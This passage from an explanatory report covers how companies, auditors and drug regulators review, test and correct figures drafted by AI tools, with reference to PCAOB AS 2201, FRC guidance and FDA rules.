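| $100 | 60 |
| $500 | 300 |
| $10,000 | 6,000 |
| $1 million | 600,000 |

So a company can realistically gather enough evidence to stop checking every background detail, but not to stop checking net income. The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the tool hasn't changed. Companies shouldn't use it to decide how to review a dose, for the same reasons they shouldn't use the cost rule.

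The company can get further evidence from a parallel run, in which it does the full review for two or three quarters and records what the lighter one would have missed. After it switches to the lighter review, someone should keep checking a random sample of the figures that no longer get a full review.

Going back to full review should take much less evidence. Suppose the company switched because it believed no more than 1 percent of figures were wrong, and it now checks 100 figures each quarter. It could restore full review whenever it finds three or more errors. If the true rate is still 1 percent, it would find that many by chance in about 8 percent of quarters. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, the company would catch the rise in the first quarter about 88 percent of the time, assuming the checker misses nothing.

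Some events should restore full review without waiting for a sample:

- The supplier changes the model, or the company changes the prompt, the source system or the settings.
- The company uses the tool for a new kind of document, or for the first report after an acquisition.
- An experienced reviewer leaves.
- A wrong figure escapes that could have misled an investor or harmed a patient.

In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for audit firms, the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, suggests similar reasons for retesting a tool and adds two more, revised standards and the passage of time.

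After a model change, the company should repeat the planted-error test as well as the test of the tool, because the new model may make fewer errors but ones that reviewers catch less often. Small tests can't show whether reviewers have become better or worse at catching errors. A fall from 14 of 20 planted errors caught to 10 of 20 could easily be chance, and reliably detecting a true drop from 70 to 50 percent would take about 93 planted errors in each test.

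### How an external auditor tests the review

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, requires the auditor to test a control's design and then its operation. A control is well designed if it could prevent or detect a material error when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually carry it out that way.

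In the invented example from the last section, the treasury accountant Ortiz looked up 13 debt figures before opening the AI draft. To test the design of this review, the auditor could do a walkthrough, which means following one loan from the signed agreement through the ledger and the draft to the published note, and questioning the staff at each step. The auditor might find that the ledger extract omits a subsidiary. The review would then have a design flaw, however carefully Ortiz did it.

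For the test of operation, AS 2201 ranks four kinds of evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the auditor does | What the auditor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks Ortiz how she reviews the paragraph | Whether she does what she describes |
| Observation | Watches her review a draft | Whether she is as careful when nobody is watching |
| Inspection | Reads her record and opens the saved extract | Whether she looked up the figures before seeing the draft |
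| Re-performance | Repeats her review on the tool's original draft | Whether she did as well in other quarters |

Inquiry alone is never enough to test whether the sign-off works. Re-performing the review requires the tool's original output, because the corrected draft no longer contains the errors Ortiz was supposed to find.

Under AS 2201, an auditor who finds no errors in the published debt figures can't infer from this that the review works, although the result can affect how much more testing is necessary. A finance chief also can't count on the auditor to catch what her team misses, because the audit isn't part of the company's controls.

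Under the standard, a control can be effective even if staff occasionally depart from it, and an auditor needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. This difference in evidence supports making it easier to restore full review than to reduce it.

A planted-error test by internal audit could count as evidence, even though planting errors is not among the four tests, because the auditor may use work by company staff who are competent and objective. The same test by the team that runs the drafting tool probably couldn't, because under AS 2201 the auditor may not use the work of people with low objectivity, however competent they are.

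Auditors may also conclude that a fully automated control remains effective without retesting it, if it hasn't changed since the last test and the company's general controls over its systems still work. This works well for a script that compares revenue in two places, but poorly for a hosted language model that checks figures, because the model may change without notice.

### What the technology amendments add and leave out

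In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyse electronic information during an audit. For example, an auditor might compare every sale in a year with shipping records instead of testing a sample. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the 2026 audit is the first one covered for most companies with a calendar fiscal year.

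According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the amendments specify what auditors should consider when they investigate items picked out by software analysis. An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes must achieve each of them, so software used both to identify risky sales and to prove that the sales are real must do both properly.

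The amendments also cover electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as a bank's transaction file. The auditor has to evaluate whether it is reliable, since the company could have altered it. The PCAOB issued a policy statement on this requirement in September 2025, which describes it as principles-based and scalable, according to the Center for Audit Quality, a US industry body (CAQ, 2025). The requirement could matter if a company's AI tool extracts amounts from suppliers' bills and the auditor receives only the resulting table.

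The PCAOB deliberately left AI-specific matters out of its amendments, as well as how audit firms should evaluate their tools. The amendments contain no guidance on testing a paragraph that a language model wrote.

### Whether existing standards are enough

In 2024, PCAOB staff asked audit firms, mostly larger ones, and several companies about generative AI. The firms used it mainly for administration and research, including first drafts of memos, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024). Some firms banned it from audit procedures. The companies used it to draft internal documents and help reconcile accounts. These findings are now out of date, since Maurer reported 15 months later that ON Semiconductor was using AI to draft whole sections of its management discussion.

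Some of the firms had not changed their review policies and expected supervisors to be equally diligent whether or not AI had helped with the work. But equally diligent supervisors may catch fewer errors in a fluent AI draft than in a junior auditor's rough one. Some companies also worried that inconsistent output would be hard to audit.

The firms told the staff that PCAOB standards were not an obstacle to using generative AI. This is not quite a claim that the standards are sufficient, and audit firms have an interest in flexible rules. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that board member George Botic invited views on updating the standards because of the growing use of AI. The chair, Jim Logothetis, believes that AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's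 Logothetis*.

The board has kept the question open. Its May 2026 plans included research into what it may need to do about technology-based tools used by auditors and companies (Deloitte, *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities*, 2026). It was the only project kept from the previous leadership's 2025 agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). On 23 June the PCAOB (2026) asked for comments on its standard-setting and research agendas, and around the end of September it updated them (Bramwell, *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*, 2026).

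The board has also amended QC 1000, its standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and they take effect on 15 December 2026, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

AS 2201 covers most of what should be checked in a human review of AI-drafted figures, because its requirements apply to the reviewer and her evidence no matter who or what wrote the draft. Its weakness is that auditors must judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through, but don't have to quantify that possibility. A company can therefore pass its audit without knowing whether its reviewers catch 40 or 90 percent of wrong figures.

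### When auditors use AI themselves

Auditors who use AI have the same problem as the companies they audit. The FRC's March 2026 guidance divides the risk to an audit into three parts.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool invents, omits or distorts something, reasons badly or contradicts itself | A summary of board minutes leaves out a lawsuit |
| Misuse of output | The output is sound, but the auditor misunderstands it | The tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts, and the auditor takes this for a summary of everything in them |
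| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's approved method doesn't meet auditing standards | The firm treats a quick AI scan of every contract as equal to detailed tests of some |

In the FRC's lease example, the auditor might overlook other obligations in the contracts that belong in the accounts. Checking the summary against the leases would not help, because every line could be correct.

The FRC recommends reducing these risks through tool design, formal testing before use, staff training and human review. A firm can do less of one if it does more of another. For example, if auditors write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, so the output may need closer review.

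Reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a deficient output. They should judge whether it is complete, accurate, consistent and suitable for its purpose, and stay alert to automation bias. They may also form an independent view. For example, an auditor reviewing an AI-generated list of risks might write her own list and compare the two. With an agentic tool, people may also have to check intermediate results or authorise the next step, because a small early error can grow as other parts of the system build on it.

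Two illustrative examples lead to very different amounts of review. In one, a language model summarises a client's board minutes. The tool numbers each passage, summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all of them and then combines the results, citing the passages it used. The auditor must still read the minutes herself. She looks more closely at the cited passages if the summary conflicts with what she knows about the company or affects her assessment of risk. The FRC's hypothetical firm considered a lighter review but doubted that current models were consistent enough. The tool therefore saves little reading time, and its main benefit is to help the auditor see where to concentrate.

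In the other example, a tool selects sales contracts for detailed testing. A model extracts terms that suggest a risk of misstated revenue, such as refunds or contingent payments, and evaluates those that need judgement. Ordinary code turns the results into a score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold. She considers whether the selection fits her understanding of the company, but nobody reviews the classification contract by contract. The tool flags uncertain cases for human help. The firm can lower the threshold and test more contracts to make up for extraction mistakes.

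This is exception-only review, and it has the same weakness as the confidence scores in the OCBC tests. If the model confidently misreads a refund clause, the contract gets a low score and the auditor may never open it. The FRC tells auditors to watch for signs of trouble among the low-scoring contracts while they test the others. Testing a random sample of the low-scoring contracts would be a stronger safeguard, but the example doesn't include that step.

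The FRC openly labels unreviewed AI output on its own website. An AI tool converted the guidance from PDF into a web page, and a notice at the top warns that nobody has verified the result and directs readers to the official PDF. That is acceptable for a convenience copy that links to a reliable original, but a company couldn't put the same notice on its balance sheet.

### What a drug inspector asks to see

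US rules require drug manufacturers to keep their GMP records readily available for inspection. For an AI-drafted specification or master production record, an FDA investigator could reasonably ask for:

- the written procedure for reviewing AI drafts, with the quality unit's approval
- the approved document, its earlier versions and the audit trail
- the source of each critical figure, such as the tablet strength in the approved application
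- training records for the people who signed
- tests of the AI tool, and records of any changes to it
- complaints and investigations that involved a wrong figure

The investigator may trace one figure, such as the strength of a 0.25 mg tablet, by comparing the carton, the specification and the master production record with the application and asking who confirmed the strength at each stage. The audit trail can also show how long after drafting a document was approved. A quality manager who approved a 60-page procedure four minutes after the tool produced it would struggle to explain how she had reviewed it.

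Signers should be able to answer questions without the tool's help. Purolea blamed its AI agent for what the firm didn't know, but doing so didn't help.

FDA generally doesn't ask for the results of a company's internal quality audits, so that companies aren't afraid to look for their own problems. A company might still choose to show its planted-error results, since they would be more persuasive than a signature. An investigator who finds significant problems gives the company a written list of them at the end of the inspection, and a poor response can lead to a warning letter.

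### When a wrong figure escapes into the accounts

When someone finds a published error, the company has to correct it and look for others with the same cause. It should also work out whether the tool, the software or a reviewer should have caught the error, and include a similar one in the next planted-error test.

How a company corrects an error in its financial statements depends on whether the error is material. If it is, the company restates the accounts, and it must tell the SEC within four business days of concluding that investors should no longer rely on the old ones. If an error was too small to matter in any past year but has built up so much that correcting it all at once would distort the current year, the company revises the old figures the next time it publishes them. It can usually correct other small errors in the current period. Wrong figures outside the statements need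 correcting too, and Lyft corrected one on its earnings call.

A restatement can cost executives money even if they did nothing wrong. Companies listed on US exchanges must recover bonuses that executives would not have earned on the corrected figures. In the earlier freight example, the company reported earnings of $0.52 per share instead of $0.50. If the chief executive had received a bonus for beating the $0.51 forecast, she would have to repay it even though she never saw the freight bill.

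AS 2201 treats restating accounts to correct a material error as an indicator of a material weakness. It treats a material error that the auditor finds in the current accounts the same way, if the company's own controls would have missed it. Neither automatically proves a material weakness, but management would need to explain convincingly why controls that let a material error through were adequate.

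The company can fix the weakness before year-end and still report effective controls if the new review has run long enough for the auditor to test it. A procedure adopted in the last week of December probably hasn't. A second reviewer or a budget comparison can compensate for a weak first review only if it is precise enough to catch a material error.

### When a wrong figure escapes into a drug label

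A US company with an approved application must alert the FDA within three working days of learning that a printed label could cause people to mistake one drug for another. A carton with the wrong strength could well qualify. The company then usually recalls the affected lots voluntarily. It has to decide whether to retrieve them only from wholesalers or also from pharmacies and patients, and whether to warn the public. In the EU, manufacturers must inform the authorities of any defect that could lead to a recall.

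A wrong dose in the prescribing information is harder to withdraw because doctors may have already read it, and reference works and prescribing software may have copied it. The company needs to correct the text, which may have to wait for FDA's approval. Meanwhile, it can write to doctors. In its rules, FDA suggests marking the envelope "Important Correction of Drug Information" so that the letter doesn't look like advertising.

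US manufacturing rules also require companies to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already left the factory. The investigation must cover other batches and other products that the same failure may have affected. Endo widened its clonazepam recall after a further investigation. For an AI-drafted figure, an equivalent investigation means checking every document that came from the same prompt, model version or source file.
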